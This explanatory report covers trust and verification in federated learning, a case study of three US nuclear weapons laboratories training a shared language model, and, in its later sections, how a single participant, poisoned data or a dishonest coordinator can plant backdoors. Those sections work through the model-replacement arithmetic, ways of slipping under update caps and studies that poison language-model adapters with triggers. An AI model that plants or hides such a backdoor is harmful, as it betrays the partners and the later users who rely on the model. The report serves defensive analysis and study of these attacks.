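# Trust and verification in decentralised machine learning, and the limits on national use

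## How federated learning works and who has to trust whom

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data at home. Each party, called a participant, trains the current model on its own records and sends out only an update, which is the resulting change in the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A coordinator combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends it back to the participants. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), while working at Google on models that learn from users' phones. By 2019, Google was using it for its phone keyboard, and Apple for its own keyboard and the "Hey Siri" voice detector (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019).

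Banks are a clear example of why federated learning appeals to organisations. *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), an introduction that the British government unit CDEI produced with the American standards institute NIST, uses this example. Banks that want a joint fraud detector would normally have to copy their customers' transactions onto one central server. A thief or a dishonest owner could then take everything at once, and the law may forbid the copying anyway. Agencies that hold classified records face the same obstacle, usually under stricter rules. Federated learning removes the need to copy the data, but participants still have to rely on others, and McMahan and colleagues said from the start that this includes placing some trust in the coordinator.

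### A training round, step by step

The coordinator starts each round by choosing participants and sending them the current weights and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data. The program measures the model's error on a small batch of examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch, often passing over the whole local dataset several times. The participant then returns its update. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone system runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

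The usual rule for combining updates is federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe as the most widely used. Let wₜ be the shared model at the start of round t, nₖ the number of examples that participant k holds, n the number that all participants in the round hold together, and Δₖ participant k's update. The new model is

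wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

so each update counts in proportion to its owner's share of the data. (McMahan and colleagues average the participants' finished models instead of their updates. The result is the same, because everyone started from wₜ and the shares add up to one.)

For example, three participants might train a model with a single weight. They hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and send updates of +1, +2 and −1. Their shares of the data are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.1, and the shared weight rises by 0.1 even though the largest participant's update was negative. The coordinator never sees the data, so unless it has another source, it must also trust each participant to report nₖ, its number of examples, truthfully. If the smallest participant claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, the shares become 0.91, 0.03 and 0.06, and the weight rises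 by 0.91.

If every participant takes one training step using all of its data, the weighted average of their models equals the model that a single computer would have produced by taking one step on the pooled data. This is no longer true when participants take many steps before averaging, but they need to communicate far less. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the one-step method. They also found that successful averaging depended on the models starting from the same weights. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. Averaging two networks that had started from different random weights produced a bad model, but when both had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore sends every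 participant the same model at the start of each round, so a hostile participant also gets a current copy.

### Phones, institutions and two close relatives

Engineers call federated learning across phones "cross-device" and federated learning across institutions "cross-silo". The two use the same algorithm but have little else in common. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives a range of up to millions of participants for cross-device systems and usually no more than a hundred for cross-silo systems. A phone has no fixed identity in the system, often drops out and will probably contribute to a given model only once. A hospital or bank is known by name, is nearly always online and takes part in most rounds. National uses are cross-silo, since the parties are a few agencies, laboratories or allied forces.

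An attacker who controls one phone among millions may achieve nothing, but Avent and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls one of only a few participants could have an enormous effect. Such an attacker can also attack in every round and adjust as the model changes. But in institutional systems, the coordinator knows exactly who the participants are and can bind them by contract. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who build, study or use these systems. Every project they heard about ran inside an existing relationship under a legal contract, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. The interviewees worked mainly in healthcare, finance and general research, so applying these findings to security agencies takes some inference.

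The formula above applies when participants hold the same kind of record about different people or events. Sometimes they hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town might. In that case, they exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of whole-model updates, and the training procedure depends much more on the type of model.

Fully peer-to-peer training has no coordinator. Each participant trains locally and then averages its model with those of a few neighbours in a network. There is no single shared model during training, but a well-designed procedure gradually brings the local models to the same solution. Allies who cannot agree on whose server to use could train this way, but as Avent and colleagues point out, somebody still has to choose the model, the algorithm and the settings, and find the fault when training goes wrong. They count resistance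 to malicious participants among the main open challenges of the approach. There is also no single place where anyone could compare all the updates.

A company that trains one model across several of its own data centres may run the same algorithm as a group of separate institutions, and Avent and colleagues include geographically separate data centres among the possible participants in an institutional system. But because the company owns every site, it can inspect every machine, replace any operator and, in most cases, read every dataset. Its remaining risks are intruders, faulty equipment and disloyal staff. A government is in this position only if one authority actually controls all the sites. Agencies with separate chains of command and secrecy rules look more like separate institutions, regardless of their constitutional status.

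### How a participant can corrupt the model

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through false training data or a manipulated update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, such as by swapping their labels, but lets the training program run as intended. In model poisoning, the attacker bypasses the program and sends any update they choose, even one that no dataset would have produced. Security researchers call a participant that may send anything, through fault or malice, "Byzantine". False data reach the coordinator as a false update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They suspected that model poisoning is the stronger attack but knew of no formal proof.

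One advantage of data poisoning for an attacker is that it does not require access to a participant's computers if the attacker can influence what the participant collects. This is a problem for an intelligence service that trains on observations of an adversary, because the adversary controls part of what there is to observe.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy and, at worst, prevents training from producing a usable model. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen, leaving its accuracy on other inputs normal. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. Routine testing will probably expose a serious untargeted attack but may well miss a backdoor.

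### Who relies on whom

Trust means relying on what another party says or does without being able to check it. Federated learning involves at least four relationships of this kind, and there is less evidence available in each than one might expect.

The coordinator relies on participants to have the data they claim, label it properly and run the agreed program. A participant may be hostile, honest but hacked, or may just have a bug in the software that prepares its records. It may also be a free rider, a term that *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses for a participant that takes the shared model without contributing its data. The coordinator's only evidence about each participant in a round is normally its update, a long list of numbers. *FLTrust* (2020), a proposal for judging updates, assumes that any participant could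 be malicious and that the coordinator has no trusted reference for comparison. Asking participants how well their local models perform does not help much, because a malicious participant can misreport the score, as *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) notes.

The coordinator could test every returned model itself, but *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* notes that this may take an unacceptable amount of computation when the model is large and there are many participants. With a dozen institutions, computation matters less, and the harder problem is likely to be finding suitable test data that the coordinator may lawfully hold. An unusual update does not prove misconduct, because honest differences in data also produce unusual updates. An interviewee from oncology told Kuo and colleagues that CT scans differ between hospitals even in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast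 dye. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that attackers can exploit these differences.

Participants send the coordinator a stream of updates, from which it may learn something about their records, and accept whatever model comes back. A dishonest coordinator could keep the updates, leave some of them out of the average or add changes of its own. Avent and colleagues observe that anyone who takes over the coordinator can easily mount an untargeted attack or plant a backdoor. A participant sees the next model but not the other participants' updates, so it cannot recompute the average and has to rely mostly on institutional assurances. One platform operator told Kuo and colleagues that the firm reassures its partners with accreditations, a governance officer and the explanation that no data leave the site. The operator also said the firm was not really using privacy-enhancing technologies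 because its collaborations did not require them.

Some designs place limited trust in the coordinator. *MYSTIKO* (2020), a system for companies and hospitals, assumes a coordinator that follows the rules but is curious about individual participants' data. Avent and colleagues suggest a "trusted-but-verified" coordinator, which could still cheat but would very probably be caught and lose reputation, money or legal standing. That threat deters a company with customers to lose. How well it would deter a government agency depends on what the agency's partners could do after catching it.

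Participants also have to trust each other, though many never communicate directly. A rival might try to work out another's data from the models it receives, poison the shared model, or benefit without contributing. The evidence is weakest for this kind of trust. In one finance project that Kuo and colleagues describe, the outside partners did not want to talk to each other and dealt only with the lead institution. The contract holds such a group together by setting out the training protocol, the data each side will bring, who may use the model and the penalties for a breach. Kuo and colleagues' interviews also suggest that networks tend to form among organisations of similar size, because those with the least data gain the most from a shared model and larger ones resent this.

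Kuo and colleagues say that contracts provide no extra defence against an attack. They do give the injured party a legal means of retaliation, which has been enough for hospitals and banks to go ahead. This arrangement looks weaker between states, because allies often differ greatly in size and it is hard to imagine one intelligence service suing another to enforce a penalty clause.

Finally, the model's later users have to trust everyone else, often without having signed any agreement. An investigator at a bank or an analyst in a ministry may receive a model that performs badly on their kind of case, or one with a backdoor that no honest participant knows about. They normally judge the model by its test results, but Avent and colleagues caution that overall accuracy and accuracy for each participant may not be enough to reveal a backdoor. An interviewee in finance told Kuo and colleagues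 that a model needs approval before use and continuous monitoring afterwards, since it can meet its target in testing and miss it later. Participants also have to trust whoever ends up holding the model because, as CDEI explains, an outsider can sometimes infer facts about the training data from it.

### Verification, audit and three claims to keep apart

Verification means checking a claim about data, computation or a model using evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. In an audit, somebody independent examines a party's records, systems and conduct against an agreed standard. An audit may include verification, but it may also rely on documents that the audited party wrote, and everyone else then has to trust the auditor. Federated learning makes ordinary auditing awkward because the natural way to check a training set is to look at it, and the participants chose this method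 to keep outsiders from seeing their data.

People who vouch for a federated model tend to conflate three claims: that the data were genuine, that the training was done as agreed, and that the resulting model is safe to use. The first is about the world, specifically whether the records describe real events and are labelled correctly. The second is about whether a computation was carried out as agreed. The third is about how the model behaves in a particular task, and a model that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

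None of these claims guarantees another. Suppose a foreign service puts mislabelled images of vehicles into a border agency's archive. If the agency runs the agreed program on the archive correctly, it could give a perfect proof of its computation even though the model has learned something false. Or suppose hospitals train faithfully on genuine scans, all from adults, and a clinic then uses the model on children. The model may still be dangerous. A free rider, by contrast, breaks the agreement on training but may do the model little harm.

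Different claims require different evidence, and the most developed technical tools check claims about the training. These tools include zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data, and secure hardware that can sign a statement identifying the code it has loaded. Avent and colleagues describe two uses for such tools. A coordinator could prove that it combined the updates as promised, and a participant could prove that its input lies within a permitted range, although a forged record can also lie within that range.

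Verifying the data itself is harder. Avent and colleagues suggest that a phone might one day certify that it computed its update correctly from pictures taken by its own camera, but it would still certify an update computed from pictures of a staged scene. Checking further requires someone with access to examine the records or how the participant gathered them, and if the data is classified, everyone allowed to do so may work for the participant. Tests of the finished model can provide some evidence of safety, but they cover only the inputs that testers thought to try, and an attacker has good reason to pick a trigger that testers wouldn't think of.

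## One model across three US nuclear weapons laboratories

Three American nuclear weapons laboratories have trained a shared language model without pooling their documents. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore all work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Each laboratory has its own staff, records and supercomputers, but a single agency funded the project, so they fall somewhere between one company with several data centres and a group of independent institutions. In December, Sandia Lab News (2025) announced the prototype in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Its builders named it Chandler, after a city in Arizona that they regard as a symbolic midpoint between the sites.

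Most of the technical detail comes from Carlson (2026), *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*. Carlson, a Sandia data scientist, presented these slides in August at Sandia National Laboratories' *machine and deep learning workshop* (2026).

### Why the documents stayed apart

The laboratories wanted a model that could answer questions about their own work. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial language models often answer questions about NNSA's missions badly because their developers lack access to the laboratories' specialised data. On the project page *ASC Federated Models*, Sandia National Laboratories gives the larger aim of shortening modernisation work that now takes more than a decade.

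No laboratory could collect the others' files, although all three worked for the same agency. Carlson and his colleague Chris Siefert cited restrictions on sharing documents between the laboratories when they described the project at FLARE Day, an online event that NVIDIA (2025) held for users of its federated learning software. Many organisations let a language model look up passages in their files while it answers, but this would not have avoided the restrictions because it requires access to the files.

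A model trained on the documents could pass on useful knowledge without revealing the text. How well this works depends on how much of the text the model memorises, and Sandia Lab News listed memorisation as a subject for further research.

### How the system works

The team started with open models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters (also called weights), and later added NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. It continued training these models on new text. All three laboratories therefore began with identical weights, which McMahan and colleagues had found important for successful averaging.

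At each laboratory, a small program runs on a login node, the shared computer through which users reach a supercomputer. In each round, the program queues a training job on the supercomputer. Torchtitan, Meta's open-source training library, runs the job, and the program then sends the new weights to a coordinator on a login node at Sandia. NVFlare, NVIDIA's open-source federated learning software, manages the exchange. The team also evaluated Flower and APPFL as alternatives, but Carlson says it has used NVFlare for most of the work.

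In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) confirm that only weights pass between the sites. Each participant opens its own encrypted tunnel to the coordinator, so Sandia does not need to log in to the other laboratories' machines. Livermore's supercomputer uses AMD processors while the other two laboratories use NVIDIA's, but the difference was manageable. On both kinds, training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to the 32 the team tested.

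In September 2025, the team described a method called swarm learning, in which a server directs the work but a randomly chosen participant combines the weights. That participant must hold several copies of the model in memory, and the participants' login nodes had little to spare, so the team switched to a central coordinator for its larger models. The switch also changed who had to trust whom. Sandia is now both a participant and the permanent coordinator, so it receives the other two laboratories' weights separately in every round, while they see only the averaged weights.

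Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 GB and describes the weights as 32-bit numbers, and Kotevska and colleagues repeat this, but these figures are inconsistent. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so 70 billion of them take 280 GB. At 16 bits they take 140 GB, or about 130 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes instead of a billion. NVIDIA reports the same halving for a smaller model, from 5,716 MB at 32 bits to 2,858 MB at 16. The 130 GB is therefore almost certainly the size of 16-bit weights, and a coordinator that worked in 32 bits would need twice as much memory for each copy.

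The laboratories also needed permission to exchange weights, because weights computed from restricted documents that they could not exchange may themselves be sensitive. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme funded the project, and the programme's executives at the three laboratories agreed a memorandum of understanding that allowed the transfers. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the programme at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that the memorandum covers both data management and the procedure for transferring weights. Sandia Lab News did not report whether it sets penalties or lets one laboratory inspect another's data.

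### The test on public papers

The team needed data that it could also pool, so that it could compare federated training with training on the pooled data. It used papers posted since January 2024 on arXiv, a public archive of scientific work. These papers were new to the models, because Llama 3's training data ended in December 2023. The team split the papers' roughly 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) evenly into three parts.

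The team planned three versions of each model. One trained on all the papers in one place, another on Sandia's third alone, and the federated version on all three parts over eight rounds of averaging. Each run went through its data twice, and the federated run took as many training steps in total as the pooled one. Carlson gives these training times:

| Model size (parameters) | All data in one place | Sandia's third only | Federated |
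|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished |

The largest model trained faster than the middle one because the team gave it 64 processors instead of 4, so only times in the same row are comparable.

The federated run took 4 hours longer than training on Sandia's third of the data alone for the smallest model, and 13 hours longer for the middle one. The times would have been about equal if three equally fast sites had worked in parallel without delays. Carlson notes that the federated times can include waiting in the supercomputers' queues. Moving the weights and waiting for the slowest site presumably took up the rest, but he does not separate these delays, so the time added by federation itself is unknown. The federated runs still finished well before the pooled ones, probably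 because three machines were sharing the work.

It is also unclear how far these runs tested cooperation between laboratories. Carlson lists the machines as Hops, El Dorado and RZAdams, but Sandia News' *AI and Computing* places the first two at Sandia, so the timings may not come from one machine at each laboratory.

### Missing quality results

Training times don't measure the quality of the shared model. Carlson says the team chose the arXiv papers so that it could compare the quality of federated and pooled training, but he gives no scores. Sandia Lab News reported that researchers had tested the final model's output but gave no results, and Kotevska and colleagues report only training speed for this project. Carlson says performance improved when the team added reinforcement learning, in which another language model judges the answers, though this made training much more demanding. This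 compares training methods, so it doesn't show how much quality the laboratories lose by keeping their data apart.

Good scores on the arXiv papers would also only partly show how well averaging works on the laboratories' own documents. The arXiv test split similar papers evenly, which is about the easiest case for averaging, whereas the laboratories' documents are unevenly divided. Sandia's initial set held about 150 million tokens, roughly a fifth of its share of the arXiv test.

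A related experiment at other Department of Energy laboratories did produce results on model quality. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on public chemistry data using four supercomputers. Each machine worked on a different kind of problem, such as predicting reactions or converting between chemical names and formulas. Over eight rounds, the shared model's test loss (a measure of its error) fell from 1.39 to 0.37 and stayed below that of every local model.

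So averaging can combine what separate sites have learned. But the local models were at a disadvantage, because each had trained on only one kind of problem and the test covered them all. A harder test would compare the averaged model with one trained on the pooled data. The weapons laboratories set up that comparison but have not published it.

### What went wrong, and what nobody reported testing

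Carlson reports practical difficulties among honest partners. Memory was the first obstacle, and the software's developers largely removed it by sending weights in a more compact form and streaming them from files. Long runs still fail, so the software needs to save its progress and resume after a crash. The coordinator and participants must also stay synchronised throughout a run, though each is active for only a small part of it, and training can stop if they don't. Li and colleagues avoided some of this by reserving 64 nodes on each of four supercomputers so that they could all train at the same time. In a smaller trial without reservations, queueing delays varied unpredictably and sometimes took up most of the total time.

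These problems overlap with trust because Sandia might not be able to tell a crash at another laboratory from deliberate interference. The coordinator waits for every laboratory before it averages, so a laboratory that stops responding for either reason holds up the others.

The project requires the three laboratories to trust one another. Carlson and Siefert told an NVIDIA audience that each laboratory may use the training software and methods it prefers, so Sandia cannot assume that Los Alamos and Livermore ran the same program. Comparing the updates would not help much either, because a suspicious update could be compared with only two others. Los Alamos and Livermore must trust Sandia with their separate weights, and all three must trust each other with a finished model that may have memorised some of their documents.

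None of the public accounts describes a test for poisoned updates or for leakage of training data. The laboratories may have run such tests and would have good reasons not to publish the results. Kotevska and colleagues say that controls and release reviews manage the remaining risk of sharing weights, but they describe neither. They also concede that nobody has validated methods for measuring leakage from shared weights on systems of this size, or for tracing a leak to the participant responsible.

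On whether a site can safely run code that somebody else wrote, they recommend that independent reviewers sign each program and that each site decide whose signatures to accept. They do not say that the weapons laboratories work this way.

### Did the laboratories use classified data?

Training on classified data was the goal from early on. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA programme, told Sandia Lab News in 2025 that the agency would need to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. By May 2026, Sandia was promoting federated language models at a public exhibition as a way to keep NNSA's data secure (*Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo*, Sandia Lab News, 2026).

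Kotevska and colleagues come closest to confirming that it has happened. They describe the arXiv experiments as unclassified, but report that the team installed the system on larger classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, the world's second-ranked supercomputer in June 2026, and later trained models on proprietary data from all three laboratories. In an appendix, they add that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce "the classified portion" of the work.

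The system therefore clearly runs on classified computers, and some of its training data were probably classified. But Kotevska and colleagues never say outright that any of the data were classified. "Proprietary" data are not necessarily classified, and a classified computer can also process unclassified documents.

### Why this is a favourable case

Even with classified data, the three laboratories would have an easier task than most groups of agencies, and a much easier one than a group of states. NNSA funds the project and oversees all the participants, so it can settle a dispute or stop the work. Staff who handle nuclear secrets hold clearances from the same department and answer to the same law. The laboratories had also worked together before, on a study of the data systems they would need for machine learning, *Assessment of Data-Management Infrastructure Needs for Production Use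 of Advanced Machine Learning* (Allan, Oldfield and colleagues, 2023). Kotevska and colleagues caution that Department of Energy laboratories share a security model and often the same software, so some of their lessons may not apply elsewhere.

Several countries that wanted to copy the project could use the same software, encrypted connections and base models, and sign a similar memorandum. But they would have no common agency above them, no single clearance system and no shared secrecy law. Allies can agree to recognise each other's clearances, but each government still decides what its own agencies may release and whom it will let in to check.

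This would matter most when something went wrong. If NNSA suspected that one laboratory's documents had corrupted the model, it could send a cleared investigator to examine them. A government that suspected an ally's documents would have to ask the ally for access, and might have to accept a refusal.

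## A single participant plants a backdoor

One dishonest participant can take control of the average of all participants' updates, so a test for poisoned updates would be worth running. The public accounts of the weapons laboratories' model do not mention such a test. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack two years after McMahan and colleagues named federated learning. The attacker can plant a backdoor with a single bad update.

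### Why averaging does not dilute the attack

Averaging gives some protection against a malicious participant because it dilutes each update. If ten participants hold equal amounts of data, each update counts for a tenth, so an attacker who trains on false examples and returns the result achieves a tenth of the intended change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a lone attacker who did only this in a single round failed to plant a backdoor.

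The attacker can offset the averaging by multiplying the update before sending it. Suppose the model has a single weight and the attacker wants to raise it by 0.2. The attacker sends +2.0, the coordinator divides by ten, and the weight rises by 0.2. The other nine updates enter the same average, but late in training they are small and tend to cancel out. If each lies between −0.05 and +0.05, together they can move the weight by at most 0.045.

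The same arithmetic works for millions of weights at once. Let w* be the model the attacker wants, and let the attacker hold nₐ of the n examples in the round. The attacker sends

Δₐ = (n / nₐ)(w* − wₜ)

The coordinator multiplies this by nₐ / n, the two fractions cancel, and the new model is

wₜ₊₁ = w* + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where the sum now covers only the honest participants. The attacker's model has taken the place of the shared one, apart from whatever small changes the honest updates add. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore call the method model replacement.

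Choosing different fixed weights for the average would not help. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant.

The multiplier was about 100 in both of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, but it would be only 3 for three laboratories with equal amounts of data. An update three times the usual size is much easier to mistake for an honest participant's, especially when the participants' data differ.

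### What the experiments found

The image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attacker wanted the classifier to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The text experiment treated each of 83,293 Reddit users as a participant and trained a model to predict the next word. The attacker chose the opening of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the word the model should predict next, "delicious".

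| | Images | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 83,293 |
| Participants chosen per round | 10 | 100 |
| Backdoor success just after one attacker's single update | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Effect on ordinary accuracy | none | none |
| Attackers' share of participants in a repeated attack | 1% | 0.01% (for 50% average success) |
| Share needed for a similar result with false data alone | 20% | 2.5% |

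Bagdasaryan and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the advantage of model replacement over data poisoning in the text experiment. In their introduction, they compare 8 attackers among 80,000 participants with 400 who only poison their data, which is a 50-fold advantage. They also give the share of data poisoners as 2.5%, which would be 2,000 participants and a 250-fold advantage.

In the 95 rounds after the single-update attacks, backdoor success tended to decline as honest participants kept training, although in the image task it dipped and then rose again. Even a weak text backdoor, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, perhaps because honest participants had more images resembling green cars. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the earliest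 rounds faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

These backdoors faded only because training continued. If the partners stop training and deploy the model, a backdoor planted in the final round stays in it. A phone owner cannot choose to join that round, but an institution that takes part in every round will be included in it.

Model replacement may not be practical everywhere. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it effective but less realistic than slower attacks, because the attacker must make large changes when training is nearly finished. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) write in *Attack of the Tails* that the attacker also needs near-perfect knowledge of details such as the number of participants and the amount of data. A partner in an institutional project may find these details in the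 contract, though a stranger with one phone might not know them. The attacker also doesn't need the exact multiplier, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues still got high backdoor success with smaller ones.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

An accuracy test measures how often the model is right on a sample of typical inputs. The attacker trains on ordinary examples alongside the false ones, so the model stays accurate on typical inputs. The backdoor affects only inputs that are rare or absent in the sample.

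CIFAR-10 has 30 green cars among more than 50,000 images. In a test set with the same proportion, a model that got every green car wrong would lose less than 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fluctuates more than that during ordinary training. In the text experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoors with one update. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately after the update, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

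A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor with a handful of images. Otherwise the tester has to search for it, and Wang and colleagues proved that checking a neural network for any backdoor is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Testers may still find particular backdoors, but a clean result does not prove that the network has none.

### Capping the size of an update

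Since model replacement depends on a large update, the coordinator can limit size. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a cap that shrinks any update longer than a limit M and leaves its direction alone:

Δ′ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example with ten participants, a cap of 0.5 cuts the attacker's update from 2.0 to 0.5, so the average moves by 0.05. The attacker needs at least four rounds to reach 0.2, and more if the honest participants' updates move the average in the opposite direction.

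Sun and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of them in each round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Capping the length of updates at 3 stopped the attack and barely affected ordinary accuracy, but a cap of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to the model made the looser cap more effective. Backdoors also worked less well when the attacker controlled under 1% of participants, but this helps little in a group of ten institutions, where one member is 10%.

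A cap generally protects small groups less. With a cap of 3, one attacker can move the model by 0.1 per round among 30 equal participants, but by 1.0 among three. Sun and colleagues' attack succeeded under a cap of 10, which allowed a move of only 0.33. For the same protection, three agencies would need a much tighter cap, which could also shrink their honest updates.

Caps have worked less well on text models than on image models. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a cap reduced an image backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, but left the rates for three backdoors in a Reddit model at about 60% to 70%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried a cap with added noise on their own text model. The attack remained effective when 5% of a round's participants were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop the attack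 greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Attacks that fit under the cap

Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the cap, and they acknowledged that someone who could attack in several rounds might find a better strategy. Wang and colleagues found one within a year. Their attacker keeps the poisoned model within the permitted distance of the shared model throughout training, so the cap does not alter it.

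They also picked rare inputs. In one test, the attacker taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, it taught a digit reader to misread 7s from old Swedish church records. Few honest participants had such examples, so their training did little to correct the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen a similar effect. Changing "pasta from Astoria is" to the rarer "pasta from Astoria tastes" halved the size of the update needed to make the model finish with "delicious", from 53.3 to 26.7.

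With careful tuning, the attack got past all five defences Wang and colleagues tried, including some robust aggregation rules. Attackers needed to control only 0.5% to 1% of participants. When they took part less often, the backdoor took longer to appear, but it still appeared if training ran long enough. Waiting is little burden for an institution, because it takes part in most rounds anyway. In the example above, four rounds are enough, and the weapons laboratories' test on public papers planned eight.

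The backdoor worked less well when honest participants held some of the same rare examples with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong even when they held half of those examples.

### Data sizes that nobody checks

As in the earlier example with three participants, a participant can also gain influence over the average by overstating its data size. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) proposes this as a way around existing defences. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) found that one false report, even without a backdoor, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.58% to 3.79%, depending on the training algorithm.

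An attacker can also defeat a cap by overstating how many examples it holds. Suppose the ten participants each hold 100 examples, but the attacker claims 900. The attacker's share of the average rises from a tenth to a half. Moving the weight by 0.2 now takes an update of only 0.4, which is below the cap of 0.5, so the attacker needs one round instead of four.

Institutions can close this gap more easily than phone networks can. They could fix each partner's weight in the contract, or give every partner the same weight. Equal weights would restore the limit of 0.05 per round, but a partner with much more data than the others may resent having the same weight.

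### Backdoors in shared language models

Organisations that adapt a large language model together often train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original model unchanged. They then exchange adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a backdoor is hard to find by inspecting these weights. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), however, reports that malicious adapter updates have recognisable properties.

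In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested adapters for three models with about 7 billion parameters, using ten participants and 20 rounds. Up to four participants were attackers, who multiplied their updates by only 1.2. In one test, the attackers trained the models to respond negatively when a trigger appeared. With plain averaging, this worked on Meta's Llama 2 in 44% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of trigger, and the negative response appeared in no more than about 3% of cases without one. The same attacks worked only 7% to 38% of the time on the French company Mistral's model, so a group cannot assume that results for one base model apply to another.

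Some attacks were much less stealthy. When the attackers tried to make Llama 2 obey harmful requests only after a trigger, it also obeyed 40% to 47% of them without the trigger. Chen and colleagues' filter reduced that rate to 1% or less, so the attackers' updates were the likely cause. An ordinary safety test would have caught the problem. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) taught models to refuse requests about particular groups, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party. It found a similar side effect, with both helpfulness and safety tending to fall when 20% of participants were malicious.

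A backdoor can also enter a model without a malicious participant. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), ten honest participants trained on question-and-answer data that an outsider had poisoned. The trigger could be as ordinary as the word "Firstly". When 10% of each participant's examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

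When one of the ten participants had poisoned data, at the same 10% rate, the attack's success rate stayed below 1%. With four affected, it exceeded 60%. Averaging therefore protected the group from one honest participant with bad data, because that participant did not multiply its update. It failed when the same false examples reached several participants, and two of the filters that Zhao and colleagues tested stopped working once most participants were affected. Allies could easily receive the same false examples if they buy data from the same supplier or watch the same adversary.

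Avent and colleagues' warning about a dishonest coordinator also applies to language models. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that a coordinator can plant a backdoor in one, though this was harder with smaller adapters. Checking only the participants' updates would miss the backdoor.

### What a partner would have to test

Suppose several allies train a classifier to spot military vehicles in drone images. An intruder in one ally's network wants the model to label any vehicle with a particular painted marking as civilian. The model scores 98% on 10,000 test images. If five of those images show the marking and the model gets all five wrong, they account for only 0.05 percentage points of the error, and if none shows it, the backdoor has no effect on the score.

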